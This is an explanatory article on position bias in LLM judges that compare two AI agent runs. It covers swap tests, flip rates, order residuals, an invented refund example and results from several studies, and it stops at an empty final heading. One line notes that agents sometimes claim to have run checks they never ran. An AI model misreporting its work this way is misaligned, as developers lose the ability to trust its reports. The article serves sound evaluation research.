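# Position and ordering bias when LLM judges compare two agent trajectories

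## What it means to compare two agent runs, and where order comes in

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate the output of other models. AI agents are systems in which a language model works through a task in many steps, calling software tools as it goes. Their developers often give a judge the records of two attempts at the same task and ask which went better. One record has to come first in the prompt, and the order can affect the verdict even though it carries no information about quality. Position bias is a judge's systematic preference for whichever record is in a particular position. Most of what researchers know about it comes from comparisons of short chatbot answers. Comparing whole agent runs is newer, and few people have directly measured how order affects those comparisons.

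### From a run to a prompt

An agent's trajectory, or run, is the full record of its attempt at a task. The trajectories in *AgentLens*, a benchmark for coding agents (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), include the user's messages, the agent's replies, its tool calls, file edits and commands, its attempts to verify its own work, the final response and the final state of the code. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that evaluating an agent differs from evaluating a model because the evaluator must judge whether the system behaved correctly over time, and one correct output is little evidence of that.

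A test suite can show that a bug is gone, but not that new documentation is accurate and readable. It also usually misses when an agent claims to have run checks it never ran. Podivilov and colleagues run formal checks wherever they can and use LLM judges for the rest.

A judge model takes text, so someone first has to turn the run into a log. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) write the log as numbered entries, each labelled as a user message, assistant message, tool call or tool response. The judge also gets a list of the tools, with each tool's description and the arguments it accepts. Their benchmark for judges of agent runs, Plan-RewardBench, holds 1,171 pairs of runs, with a median of nine turns and a maximum of 64. Coding sessions can involve far more activity. One agent that Podivilov and colleagues tested made 1,299 tool calls over 32 sessions, about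 40 per session, and their prompt includes a notice that parts of the transcript were removed to save space. The judge therefore compares edited versions of the runs. If the edits remove the step on which the runs differ, controlling the order in which the judge sees them won't restore that step.

### One run at a time, or two

In pointwise scoring, the judge sees and scores one run at a time, and the scores are compared afterwards. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees both runs in one prompt, so one run comes first and the other second.

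*Split and Merge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three formats for pairwise verdicts: a score for each candidate, one number on a scale from "first is better" to "second is better", and a choice of winner alone. The side-by-side judge in AgentLens uses the single scale, from −5 (first agent much better) to +5 (second agent much better).

Pointwise scoring takes fewer calls when there are many candidates. Ten runs need ten calls, while comparing every pair needs 45, since *n* runs make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. But Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) warned in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that grading answers singly may miss subtle differences between them, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than relative verdicts when the judge model changes. Li and colleagues had a judge score 80 short-answer cases on three numerical ranges and found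 that the scores didn't map linearly onto one another. In AgentLens, the single-run prompt for behavioural failures allows only 0, 0.5 or 1, so any two runs that the judge finds merely tolerable get the same score. Podivilov and colleagues use side-by-side comparison when absolute scores don't explain a practical difference between agents.

What pointwise scoring does offer is freedom from slots. With one candidate in the prompt there is no order between candidates, and position bias in the sense used here can't arise. (Other orderings remain. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, a 2026 study of scoring with rubrics, looks for position bias in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) by permuting the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores.)

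### Where the verdicts go

The simplest use of such comparisons is to let an agent attempt a task several times and keep the best attempt. Wang, Hu and colleagues tried this with four attempts per task on BFCL v4, a benchmark of tool calling. Always taking the first attempt gave an overall score of 48.71, letting the model Qwen-Plus choose gave 55.14, and a perfect selector would have reached 61.47. A weak judge, Llama-3.2-8B, got 49.41, about the same as random selection. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a similar set-up for abstract puzzles, in which a judge reads several solution traces in a single prompt. The paper lists as a limitation that the traces appear in the same order in all three judge runs. This matters because if the judge favours a position, combining three votes on the same ordering can't cancel the bias.

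Developers also use pairwise verdicts to rank agents and to catch regressions, which are changes that make an agent worse. El Filali and Bedar treat these as separate aims, because someone choosing between systems needs a ranking, while someone who has just changed a system needs to know that nothing broke. The pipeline that Podivilov and colleagues built compares the newest version of their agent with an earlier reference run and notifies maintainers when the comparison points to a degradation. If the reference run always came first, a judge biased toward the first slot would skew every comparison in the same direction, and that bias could show up in a significance test over the whole set as a change in the agent.

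Developers use other verdicts for training. A pair of runs, one preferred and one rejected, is preference data, which developers can use to train a reward model (a model that scores behaviour) or to adjust the agent directly through methods such as direct preference optimisation. A judge can also supply the reward during reinforcement learning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists position bias among the weaknesses of AI-generated feedback in this role. If a judge prefers a run because of the order in which the two were shown, that verdict becomes a label and the agent learns from it.

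### The refund example

In an invented example, a customer asks for a refund because one 40-dollar item in a 400-dollar order arrived broken. Two agents handle the request in separate runs. Both look up the order and open the shop's refund policy, which limits the refund to the price of the damaged item. Both then call the refund tool with the same order number and reason, but one agent enters 40 as the amount and the other enters 400. The tool returns the same confirmation in both runs, and both agents close with the same message that the money is on its way. The two records differ only in the amount argument of the refund call, which makes the first run correct and the second wrong.

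The table shows the prompt in both orders, with the slot that three idealised judges would pick.

| | 40-dollar run first | 400-dollar run first |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the prompt | The customer's request, the tools, the question which run was better | The same |
| Slot 1 | Order lookup, policy, refund of **40**, closing message | Order lookup, policy, refund of **400**, closing message |
| Slot 2 | Order lookup, policy, refund of **400**, closing message | Order lookup, policy, refund of **40**, closing message |
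| Judge that checks the amount against the policy | Picks slot 1 | Picks slot 2 |
| Judge that always prefers the first slot | Picks slot 1 | Picks slot 1 |
| Judge that always prefers the second slot | Picks slot 2 | Picks slot 2 |

When the 40-dollar run comes first, the careful judge and the judge that always prefers the first slot return the same correct verdict, so that verdict alone can't distinguish them. A written explanation may not help either, since a model can produce a plausible reason for a choice that the slot determined. When the runs are swapped, the careful judge picks slot 2, which now holds the 40-dollar run, while the other judge still picks slot 1 and therefore the agent that overpaid by 360 dollars. Judging the same pair in both orders is called a swap test.

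A swap test detects only whether a judge's verdict depends on order. A judge that mistook a larger refund for better service would pick the 400-dollar run in both orders and pass the test, even though both verdicts were wrong. Real judges are also rarely as extreme as the ones in the table. Usually a judge somewhat favors one position, and that preference decides the verdict only when it outweighs the difference the judge finds between the runs.

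Plan-RewardBench contains pairs much like this one. Some of its rejected runs come from rule-based edits that damage a run in a controlled way, including realistic numeric and budget mistakes.

### The 2023 findings and the swap remedy

Two groups documented position bias in LLM judges in 2023, both on single chatbot responses. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question of their benchmark twice and asked three judge models to compare the two answers in both orders. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders for 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude-v1 for 23.8%. When order swayed a verdict, the judges mostly favoured the first answer. The test was hard by design because both answers came from the same model, and Zheng and colleagues noted that even people sometimes couldn't tell them apart.

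Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, compared answers from different models and found that GPT-4 tended to prefer the answer shown first, while ChatGPT tended to prefer the one shown second. With ChatGPT as the judge, answers from the small open model Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT's own on 2.5% of 80 questions when they came first and on 82.5% when they came second. The prompt told the judge not to let the order affect its judgement, but this instruction alone did not remove the bias.

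Both groups proposed swapping the candidates and judging again. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the judge preferred the same answer in both orders, and called everything else a tie. They also mentioned assigning positions at random, which needs only one judgment per pair. This can work over many comparisons, but position can still bias any individual verdict. Wang, Li and colleagues had the judge score both answers in both orders and averaged the scores.

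Judging each pair in both orders, in some form, became the usual remedy. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) adopted this protocol after testing three small or inexpensive judges on 1,120 pairs of answers. The judges contradicted themselves on 25.3% to 76.2% of pairs when the order changed. The first remedy listed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is to swap the order and declare a tie if the two verdicts disagree. Wang, Hu and colleagues applied the practice to agent runs, showing their pairwise judges every pair in both orders and reporting the average accuracy.

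Position bias persists in models newer than those of 2023. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports swap results for three more recent judges on SummEval, a collection of text summaries. Order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons. The model chose the second slot both times in 794 of these and the first slot both times in one. Order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict in only 142 comparisons, and its lean toward one slot was much weaker. These results still come from short texts, and the judges differ so much that one model's figure is a poor guide to another's.

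### What changes when the candidates are runs

The short-answer figures may not carry over to agent runs, where the bias could be larger or smaller. One difference is that the prompt holds two long records at once. In the harder multi-turn planning tasks of Plan-RewardBench, a single run with its task context averages about 6,500 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and the longest in the benchmark is 29,622. In the refund example, the two amounts appear at the same step of their runs, so they are roughly one whole run apart in the prompt. Between two chatbot answers, the distance might be a few paragraphs.

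The slots aren't equivalent for the model either. Most language models process text from left to right, so the judge has the first run in context when it processes the second, but not the other way around. Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias might come from this architecture or from the training data, but they didn't test either explanation. If the architecture contributes, longer candidates could plausibly change the size of the effect.

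Two agent runs also share far more text than two chatbot answers to the same question, which have a topic in common but may differ in nearly every sentence. The runs start from the same request and the same tools, and competent agents often take the same first steps, so almost everything the judge reads about the refund appears twice. This leaves the judge few differences to weigh against a preference for whichever run is shown first or second.

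A small difference between two runs can outweigh everything they share. Under the planning rubric that Wang, Hu and colleagues wrote, a run gets the lowest score if the agent attributes a fact to a tool that never returned it, however well the other steps went. For safety refusals, the worst episode in the run determines the score. Judges don't reliably score this way. Wang, Hu and colleagues observed that in long runs judges often failed to penalise a final safety violation that came after a series of successful, harmless turns. This error is about content and would occur in either order, but it can let position bias decide the result. If a judge overlooks the extra zero in the refund call, the two runs look equally good, and any lean towards the first or second slot is enough to pick the winner.

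## Measuring the effect of order

One swap test shows how a judge handled one pair. To learn how much order affects the judge in general, a developer has to run the test on many pairs and count the results. Developers can count them in several ways, and the same judge can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

### The four outcomes of a swap test

The judge compares the two runs, A and B, in both orders. It names a slot each time, so the developer has to map each answer back to the run in that slot.

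If the judge sees each pair in both orders and must name a winner each time, there are four possible outcomes: run A wins twice, run B wins twice, the first slot wins twice, or the second slot wins twice. When the same slot wins twice, the winning run has changed with the order. The flip rate is the share of pairs where this happens. The net slot preference is the share of pairs where the first slot wins twice minus the share where the second slot wins twice.

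The table applies these definitions to two invented judges, each tested on 100 pairs.

| Outcome | Winning slot when A is first | Winning slot when B is first | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A wins twice | First | Second | 50 | 25 |
| Run B wins twice | Second | First | 30 | 15 |
| First slot wins twice | First | First | 20 | 30 |
| Second slot wins twice | Second | Second | 0 | 30 |
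| **Flip rate** | | | 20% | 60% |
| **Net slot preference** | | | 20 points | 0 points |

Suppose A is always the older version of an agent and B the newer one. Judge X gives the older version 70 wins when it comes first and 50 when it comes second, so its net slot preference is 20. Judge Y gives the older version 55 wins in either order, but it changes its winner on three times as many pairs as judge X when the order is swapped. A developer who compared only the totals would miss those changes and conclude that order didn't matter to judge Y.

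Whether net slot preference or flip rate matters more depends on how the verdicts are used. When a judge compares two agents over many runs, pairs where it picks the first slot in either order cancel out pairs where it picks the second, so the net slot preference is the main concern. When the judge is choosing the better of two attempts or labelling a pair for training, each verdict is used on its own, so the flip rate matters more.

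When a judge can call ties, the verdicts from the two orders can combine in nine ways. In four of these, one order gives a winner and the other a tie. The flip rate counts only changes from one winner to the other, so it excludes these four. Many papers instead report consistency, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the swap. Changes between a win and a tie lower consistency, so 100% minus consistency is only an upper limit on the flip rate.

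### When the judge gives a score

Some judges return a number instead of a winner. On the scale from −5 to +5 used in AgentLens, a positive score means that the run in the second slot did better. Write s(A,B) for the score with A first and B second, and s(B,A) for the score after the swap. If B is better by an amount *e*, and the second slot is worth an extra *r* whichever run it holds, then:

- s(A,B) = r + e
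- s(B,A) = r − e

Solving for the two unknowns gives the effect and the order residual, two terms that Podivilov and colleagues use:

- effect = (s(A,B) − s(B,A)) / 2
- order residual = (s(A,B) + s(B,A)) / 2

The effect is B's advantage over A, regardless of the order in which the judge sees the two runs. The residual is the part of the judge's preference that depends on the slot. It is positive when the judge favours the second slot, whereas net slot preference is positive when the judge favours the first.

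In the refund example, let A be the 400-dollar run and B the correct 40-dollar run. Suppose the judge returns +3 when B is second and −1 when B is first. The effect is 2 and the residual is 1, so the judge prefers B in both orders, but by a larger margin when B is second. If the scores are instead +3 and +1, the effect is 1 and the residual is 2, and the judge prefers whichever run is second. The verdict flips when the residual is larger than the effect, ignoring signs. A swap test that records only winners would miss the residual in the first case, because it was too small to change the winner.

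Residuals can cancel across pairs, as opposite locks do, so it helps to report their average absolute value as well as their average. The limits of the scale can also distort them. A run that would score +6 under this model can get only +5, which makes both the effect and the residual look smaller than they are.

Judging in only one order gives a single equation with two unknowns, the judge's preference between the trajectories and its slot bias, and careful prompting can't separate them. *BayesJudge* proves this for the log-odds of a judge's choice, and also proves that judging in both orders separates the two.

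### Order or chance

A judge's verdict can also change when the prompt stays the same, because language models usually generate text with some randomness. The swap test compares two calls, so some of the flips it finds may come from this randomness rather than from order.

A judge with no position bias can still pick a different winner when the order is swapped. Suppose it picks run A with probability *p*, whether A is shown first or second. If its judgments in the two orders are independent, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% at p = 0.9 and 32% at p = 0.8. The maximum is 50%, when p = 0.5 and the judge is choosing at random.

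To tell the two apart, the developer needs a baseline, which means asking the judge again in the same order. Let *p* now be the probability of picking A when A is first, and *q* the probability when A is second. The expected rates for one pair are:

- winner changes after a swap: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)
- winner changes on a repeat, averaged over the two orders: p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)
- difference between them: (p − q)²

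If A wins with probability p = 0.9 when shown first and q = 0.7 when shown second, swapping the order changes the winner 34% of the time, and repeating the comparison in the same order changes it 30% of the time, averaged over both orders. Moving A from first to second lowers its win probability by 20 points but adds only four flips per hundred tests, so a flip rate close to the repeat rate doesn't rule out a substantial order effect. The repeats should cover both orders because they change the winner 18% of the time with A first and 42% with A second, and either figure alone would be a misleading baseline.

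Net slot preference is less vulnerable to this problem. If order has no effect, random flips favour each slot equally often and cancel on average. In the example just given, the expected net preference is p − q, or 20 points, which is the whole order effect. But a judge that favours the first slot on some pairs and the second on others can have a net preference of zero. In that case, only the comparison with repeats will show that order matters.

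Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, compared how often judges of image edits reversed their verdicts after a swap in order and after an identical repeat. Each judge saw an original image, an instruction and two edited versions, and chose the better edit or called a tie. The judge qwen3.5-plus reversed 60.9% of its decisions after a swap and 10.5% on a repeat, a gap of about 50 points that ordinary variation doesn't explain. Repeat reversal rates for the five main judges ranged from 1.0% to 10.5%. A sixth judge, tested separately as a replication, reversed 45.5% of 578 verdicts after a swap and 1.2% of 590 on a repeat. The effect of order varied a lot between judges, and gemini-3.5-flash kept 89.9% of its verdicts after a swap. I would not apply these rates to agent trajectories, because the candidates were images, but the same design would work there.

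The effect can also be small. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a system of AI agents that proposes biological explanations for unexpected experimental findings. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.6, decided whether two explanations described the same mechanism. Reversing the order changed five of 180 decisions, while repeating the question in the same order changed none. Because the judge wasn't choosing a winner, this test can show whether order changes the answer, but not whether the judge favors the first or second position.

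Byun and colleagues also tested pairs in which they had made controlled edits to one explanation. Reversing the order changed seven decisions (5.6%) under each of three prompts, and repetition again changed none. The affected pairs mostly differed between prompts. Two pairs were affected under both the full and the step-by-step instructions, but no pair affected under either of these was also affected under the prompt without detailed criteria. This probably means that order changes the decision in borderline cases, and that the prompt's wording helps determine which cases are borderline.

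Where the model allowed it, both audits requested temperature 0, which makes the model choose its most probable output. This removes most of the random variation, so nearly every remaining flip comes from order, though the order effect can still be large.

### Swap results on short answers

The largest recent set of swap results covers single chatbot responses. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, showing each pair in both orders. The judges compared each pair on five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness, and could call a tie. On average, they chose the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders in 4.2%. This gives a flip rate of 19.2% and a net preference of 10.8 points for the first slot. They gave the same verdict in both orders in 64.8% of comparisons. In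 the remaining 16%, they called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other.

The averages cover very different judges, as this selection shows.

| Judge | First slot wins twice | Second slot wins twice | Verdict unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
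| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B changed about the same share of their verdicts when the two trajectories swapped places. GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured the first slot. Qwen3-32B had almost no net preference for either slot, and its verdicts mostly changed between picking a winner and calling a tie. GPT-5 leaned towards the second slot.

The effect of order also depended on the criterion. Mikhailov and colleagues computed a position score that counts +1 when the first slot wins, −1 when the second wins and 0 for a tie, averaged over both orders. Without ties, this would equal the net slot preference. The score was +0.20 for relevance and +0.06 for naturalness.

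Each judge answered each prompt only once, so there is no baseline for how often verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated. Chance can't easily explain the 10.8-point gap between the slots, since random flips would fall evenly on both, but it may account for some of the changed verdicts. The results also leave out comparisons where the judge failed to give a readable verdict in both orders. These made up 15.5% of comparisons on average, and 45.4% for the weakest judge, Phi-4-mini.

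GPT-4o-mini also appears in *BayesJudge*, where it favored the second slot, the opposite of its preference in PRIMEAPE. On pairs of text summaries, order affected 329 of its comparisons. The second slot won in both orders in 273 of these, and the first slot in 27. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the counts were 68 and 38, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the near-total preference for the second slot described earlier. The paper's percentages are shares of the order-affected comparisons, so they aren't flip rates. The two studies used different texts and prompts. A developer who has measured a judge's slot preference on one task therefore can't assume that even its direction will hold on another.

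### What an averaged accuracy hides

Papers that test judges often report accuracy averaged over both orders but not the flip rate. Wang, Hu and colleagues do this for agent runs. The average sets a maximum for the flip rate, but the actual rate could often be much lower.

Suppose one run in each pair is known to be better and the judge can't call a tie. A pair that the judge gets right in both orders counts fully towards accuracy. A locked pair counts half, because the better run is in the winning slot in exactly one of the two orders. If *a* is the averaged accuracy and *F* the flip rate, then:

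- share of pairs right in both orders = a − F/2
- share of pairs wrong in both orders = (1 − a) − F/2

Neither share can be negative, so F can be anything from zero to 2·min(a, 1 − a). At 90% accuracy, up to 20% of pairs can flip. At 70%, the judge may be right about 70 of every 100 pairs in both orders, or it may be right about only 40 in both orders and pick the same slot each time for the other 60. A judge that always picks the same slot scores exactly 50%.

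Accuracy in a single order is even harder to interpret. If a judge always picks the first candidate, its accuracy equals the share of comparisons in which the better candidate came first. In PRIMEAPE, leaving ties aside, human annotators preferred the first response in 58% to 64% of judgements on every criterion except safety, so a judge could agree with them that often by always picking the first response without reading either one.

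In Huang and colleagues' image-editing audit, qwen3.5-plus agreed with clear human preferences 49.9% of the time in the original order, close to the score of a judge that ignores the images. It picked the same winner in both orders for 31.1% of pairs, and its accuracy on those pairs was 36.7%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) reports accuracy, slot effect and consistency side by side, so readers can see details that the average hides. KC paired good short answers with copies damaged by, for example, dropping sentences, changing numbers or padding the text with repetition, so the undamaged answer is the right choice by construction. The test was small. It used one judge, a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, and ten reference answers per language. Applying five kinds of damage at two strengths to each answer produced 100 pairs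 per language.

In English, the slot effect was only +0.07, and KC called the position bias acceptable, but consistency was 0.63. The table shows the underlying counts, calculated from the published rates on the assumption that the judge never used the tie option.

| Language | Averaged accuracy | Flip rate | Highest possible flip rate | First slot wins twice | Second slot wins twice | Wrong in both orders |
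|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 37% | 37% | 22 | 15 | 0 |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 33% | 33% | 21 | 12 | 0 |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 36% | 46% | 16 | 20 | 5 |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 52% | 68% | 22 | 30 | 8 |

In English and Hindi, the judge never chose the damaged answer in both orders. All its errors came from pairs where its choice changed with the order, so the flip rate is as high as the accuracy allows. A reader couldn't tell this from "81.5% accurate" alone, because a judge that was consistently wrong about the hardest fifth of the pairs would have about the same accuracy.

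It isn't clear how many of these flips were due to order, because KC called the judge only once in each order for each pair. The 22-to-15 split in English is weak evidence of a slot preference, since 37 tosses of a fair coin would come out at least that uneven about a third of the time. The pairs also aren't independent, because each group of ten shares a reference answer.

KC extends the method to agent trajectories, with nine ways of damaging a good run. Four change a tool call by altering an argument, removing a required one, adding a meaningless one or naming the wrong tool. The other five insert an invented tool call, drop a step, corrupt a tool's result, stop the run halfway or pad it with repeated steps. The refund pair, with 400 in place of 40, is an example of an altered argument. The software shows each pair to the judge in both orders, either as a compact list of tool calls or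 as a full trace with the agent's reasoning. KC reports no judge results for any of the nine, so the figures above apply only to short answers.

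## Swap tests on agent runs

Nobody seems to have published how often a judge's verdict changes when the order of two agent runs is swapped. A search of arXiv found one swap test on full agent runs with published figures, in AgentLens, which reports average scores but not how many verdicts changed. Those averages barely changed with the order. This is reassuring for a developer who ranks two agents over a whole benchmark, but verdicts on individual pairs could still change.

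### What the AgentLens judge compares

AgentLens contains 16 Java coding scenarios. Podivilov and colleagues based some on interviews in which programmers described work they had done that day or the day before, and others on anonymised summaries of how people used the team's product. A language model plays the user with one of two personas. The default user is relaxed and steps in only when the agent has clearly failed. The "toxic" user is mildly frustrated and sometimes rude, but never misleads the agent on purpose. Each agent runs every scenario once with each persona, for a total of 32 runs.

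LLM judges assess each run on five dimensions:

- End Result: is the outcome complete and fit for what the user wanted?
- Instruction Compliance: did the agent follow explicit rules, steps and ordering?
- Pitfalls: did fixable failures, such as loops or stopping too early, hinder the user?
- Pleasantness: was the session clear, accurate and helpful from the user's side?
- Tool Calls: did the agent pick suitable tools, pass correct arguments and recover from errors?

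For each dimension, a judge first reads each run alone and writes a short review of it. The side-by-side judge then receives both runs and both reviews in one prompt and compares the agents on that dimension only. It is instructed to rely mainly on the reviews. It may consult the runs for context or to check a detail, such as an error message, but may not raise new points or revise the reviews.

The runs are long. In one published comparison of two DeepSeek agents, the first averaged about 41 tool calls and 14,500 generated tokens per session, and the second about 48 calls and 18,400 tokens, not counting tool results.

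### The order-swap figures

Podivilov and colleagues compared two pairs of agents in both orders. One pair was GLM-5.1 against itself, a close match. The other was Claude Opus 4.7 against the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. They switched off Haiku's thinking mode to widen the gap. In the table, A is the first agent named in each pair, and a positive score means that the agent in the second slot did better.

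| Pair | Dimension | Effect | Order residual | Score, A first | Score, B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 vs itself | End Result | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.19 | −0.21 |
| | Instruction Compliance | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| | Pitfalls | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Pleasantness | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| | Tool Calls | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| Opus 4.7 vs Haiku 4.5 | End Result | −0.37 | −0.02 | −0.39 | 0.35 |
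| | Instruction Compliance | −0.40 | −0.02 | −0.42 | 0.39 |
| | Pitfalls | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.43 | 0.43 |
| | Pleasantness | −0.51 | 0.01 | −0.50 | 0.52 |
| | Tool Calls | −0.44 | −0.03 | −0.48 | 0.41 |

The judge scores each pair from −5 to +5, but the project's reports convert the averages to a scale from −1 to 1, and these figures appear to use the converted scale. If so, the largest residual, 0.04, equals 0.2 points on the judge's scale.

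Opus beat Haiku on every dimension in both orders. Its smallest advantage was 0.37, and no residual in that pair exceeded 0.03.

The GLM-5.1 pair is less clear. On instruction compliance, the residual was twice the size of the effect. Both scores were negative, meaning the first slot came out slightly ahead in both orders, so the leading set of runs changed with the order. On End Result, one set of runs led by 0.20 in both orders. The lead may be luck, since the same agent can do better on one attempt than on another, or it may reflect a real difference between versions. The AgentLens leaderboard lists two versions of GLM-5.1, one self-hosted and one reached through an outside provider, with End Result scores of 71.8 and 60.0. Podivilov and colleagues don't specify which versions they used in the swap test.

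Seven of the ten residuals lean towards the first slot, one leans towards the second, and two are zero. If the eight nonzero residuals were independent and equally likely to lean either way, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 7% of the time. The evidence is weaker than the 7% figure implies, because the five dimensions in each pair probably draw on the same runs and so aren't independent.

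### Are order effects secondary?

Podivilov and colleagues conclude that order effects are secondary in these aggregate checks, but note that the test doesn't prove position bias is absent. I think this is reasonable for comparisons over a whole benchmark. When they compared Haiku 4.5 in two agent programs, a Pitfalls difference of 0.18 was statistically significant (p = 0.038), while an End Result difference of 0.14 in the DeepSeek comparison was not (p = 0.117). A constant bias of 0.04 towards one slot is small compared with either difference, though it could change whether a borderline result is significant.

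The residuals don't determine the flip rate, because they are averages over pairs and opposite leans cancel. The Pitfalls row for GLM-5.1 is all zeros. A judge that called every pair a tie would produce that row, with a flip rate of 0%. So would a judge that, in both orders, favored the first slot by three points in half the pairs and the second slot by three points in the other half, but its flip rate would be 100%.

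A large effect doesn't rule out frequent flips either. Here are two invented pairs on the judge's own scale:

| | Score, Opus first | Score, Haiku first | Winning slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | −5 | −1 | First, both times |
| Pair 2 | +1 | +5 | Second, both times |
| Average | −2 | +2 | |

Opus wins by large margins and Haiku by small ones, so the averages favour Opus equally in both orders. The effect is −2, or −0.40 on the converted scale, and the residual is zero. This nearly matches the published result for Opus and Haiku on instruction compliance, even though the winner flips in both pairs. A real judge is very unlikely to behave this way throughout a benchmark, but the published averages can't rule it out, nor can they distinguish a flip rate of 5% from one of 25%.

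In the same paper, Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same pairs of runs to see whether each model favoured agents from its own family. The two judges' scores differed on average by about 4% of the full scale, but they picked different winners in 23% of 157 comparisons. For GLM-5.1 on instruction compliance, swapping the order also shifted the scores by 4% of the scale (twice the residual). The judges' disagreement shows that a small average shift doesn't guarantee stable verdicts, but the 23% isn't an estimate of the flip rate, because two models can disagree about quality for many reasons unrelated to order.

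Podivilov and colleagues also don't name the judge in their swap test, although GPT-5.4 judged their leaderboard and the DeepSeek comparison. They don't give the number of pairs or a margin of error for the residuals, and they don't mention rerunning any pairs in the same order. Without those reruns, the −0.04 could be a slight preference for the first slot or just chance.

### What the prior reviews might do

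The reviews should reduce position bias. The judge that writes each review sees only one run, so slot order can't affect the review. The side-by-side judge then compares a few sentences about each agent instead of having to find matching steps in two long logs. If both orders reuse the same reviews, as the pipeline seems to allow, there is also less room for random variation.

The Pitfalls prompt goes further and turns most of the comparison into arithmetic. Each distinct failure carries a penalty of 1, 3 or 7 points depending on its severity, which doubles if the failure is repeated. The judge adds up the penalties for each agent, subtracts one total from the other and converts the difference to a score using a fixed table.

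In the refund example, suppose the review of the 400-dollar run lists the wrong amount as one severe failure, worth 7 points, and the other review lists nothing. The table converts a difference of 7 into a score of 2 in favour of the 40-dollar run, whichever slot it occupies. If the reviewer rated the failure medium, the difference would be 3, which the table counts as a tie. If the reviewer missed it, both totals would be zero and the pair would again tie in both orders. So a comparison can pass a swap test perfectly even when a review is wrong, because the judge receives the same review both times.

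Order can still affect the comparison through the side-by-side prompt, which always puts the first agent's review before the second's. The Pitfalls prompt also asks the judge to extract and grade the failures again, and the judge could treat the two agents differently when it does so. The instructions are also asymmetrical, since the judge has to begin its list of differences with those where the second agent did better. This may be meant to offset a preference for the first slot, but Podivilov and colleagues don't explain it.

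The test can't show how much the reviews help, because every comparison included them. The Pitfalls prompt also contains two other safeguards, the scoring formula and an instruction that order must not affect the judgement. Pitfalls is the only dimension with a residual of zero in both pairs, as one would expect if the formula worked. But cancelling biases would also produce a zero average. The paper prints only the Pitfalls version of the side-by-side prompt, so readers can't check which safeguards the other four dimensions had.

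A direct test would judge the same pairs with and without the reviews, in both orders, keeping the rest of the prompt as similar as possible. It would also repeat each order as a baseline. Until someone runs this test, developers can't assume that the small AgentLens residuals apply to judges that compare raw runs.

### Web development agents

The largest set of relevant comparisons is in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). Its dataset, ArenaWebdevPreferences, holds 6,858 pairs of websites that coding agents built. For each pair, a real user gave the same request to two anonymous models, tried both sites and voted for one. LLM judges then tried to predict the vote, judging every pair in both orders.

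The judges saw the user's request and the source code of both sites. In the main experiment, they also had evidence from a separate testing agent, in the form of a record of it clicking and typing through each finished site for up to 30 steps. The dataset includes the coding agents' runs, but the judges didn't see them, so they were comparing the two sites rather than the work that produced them.

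Chi and colleagues report accuracy averaged over the two orders. They don't report a flip rate or which slot, if any, the judge favoured, in either the main text or the appendices. Given only the code, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the users 65.6% of the time. Agreement rose to 69.1% when it also received the records of the most adaptive testing agent, which chose each action after seeing the result of the last. If the judge always picked a winner, a 69.1% average is compatible with any flip rate from zero to 61.8%.

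The 3.5-point gain is just as hard to interpret. The testing records may have corrected the verdicts on 3.5% of pairs that the judge had got wrong in both orders. Or they may have made the judge right in both orders on 7% of pairs where it had been right in only one. The second explanation would mean that better evidence made the judge less sensitive to order, a useful finding that the average doesn't show.

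The table sets out what the two studies report.

| | AgentLens swap test | ArenaWebdevPreferences |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge compares | Two coding sessions, with a prior review of each | The code of two websites, usually with screenshots or testing records |
| Judge | Not named | Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.6 Luna |
| Pairs | Not stated | 6,858 |
| Length | Not stated; about 40 to 50 tool calls per session in other AgentLens comparisons | Code capped at 32,000 tokens; up to 30 testing steps per site |
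| Flip rate | Not reported | Not reported |
| Favoured slot | First in seven of ten averages, by 0.04 at most | Not reported |

### Research, computer-use and other runs

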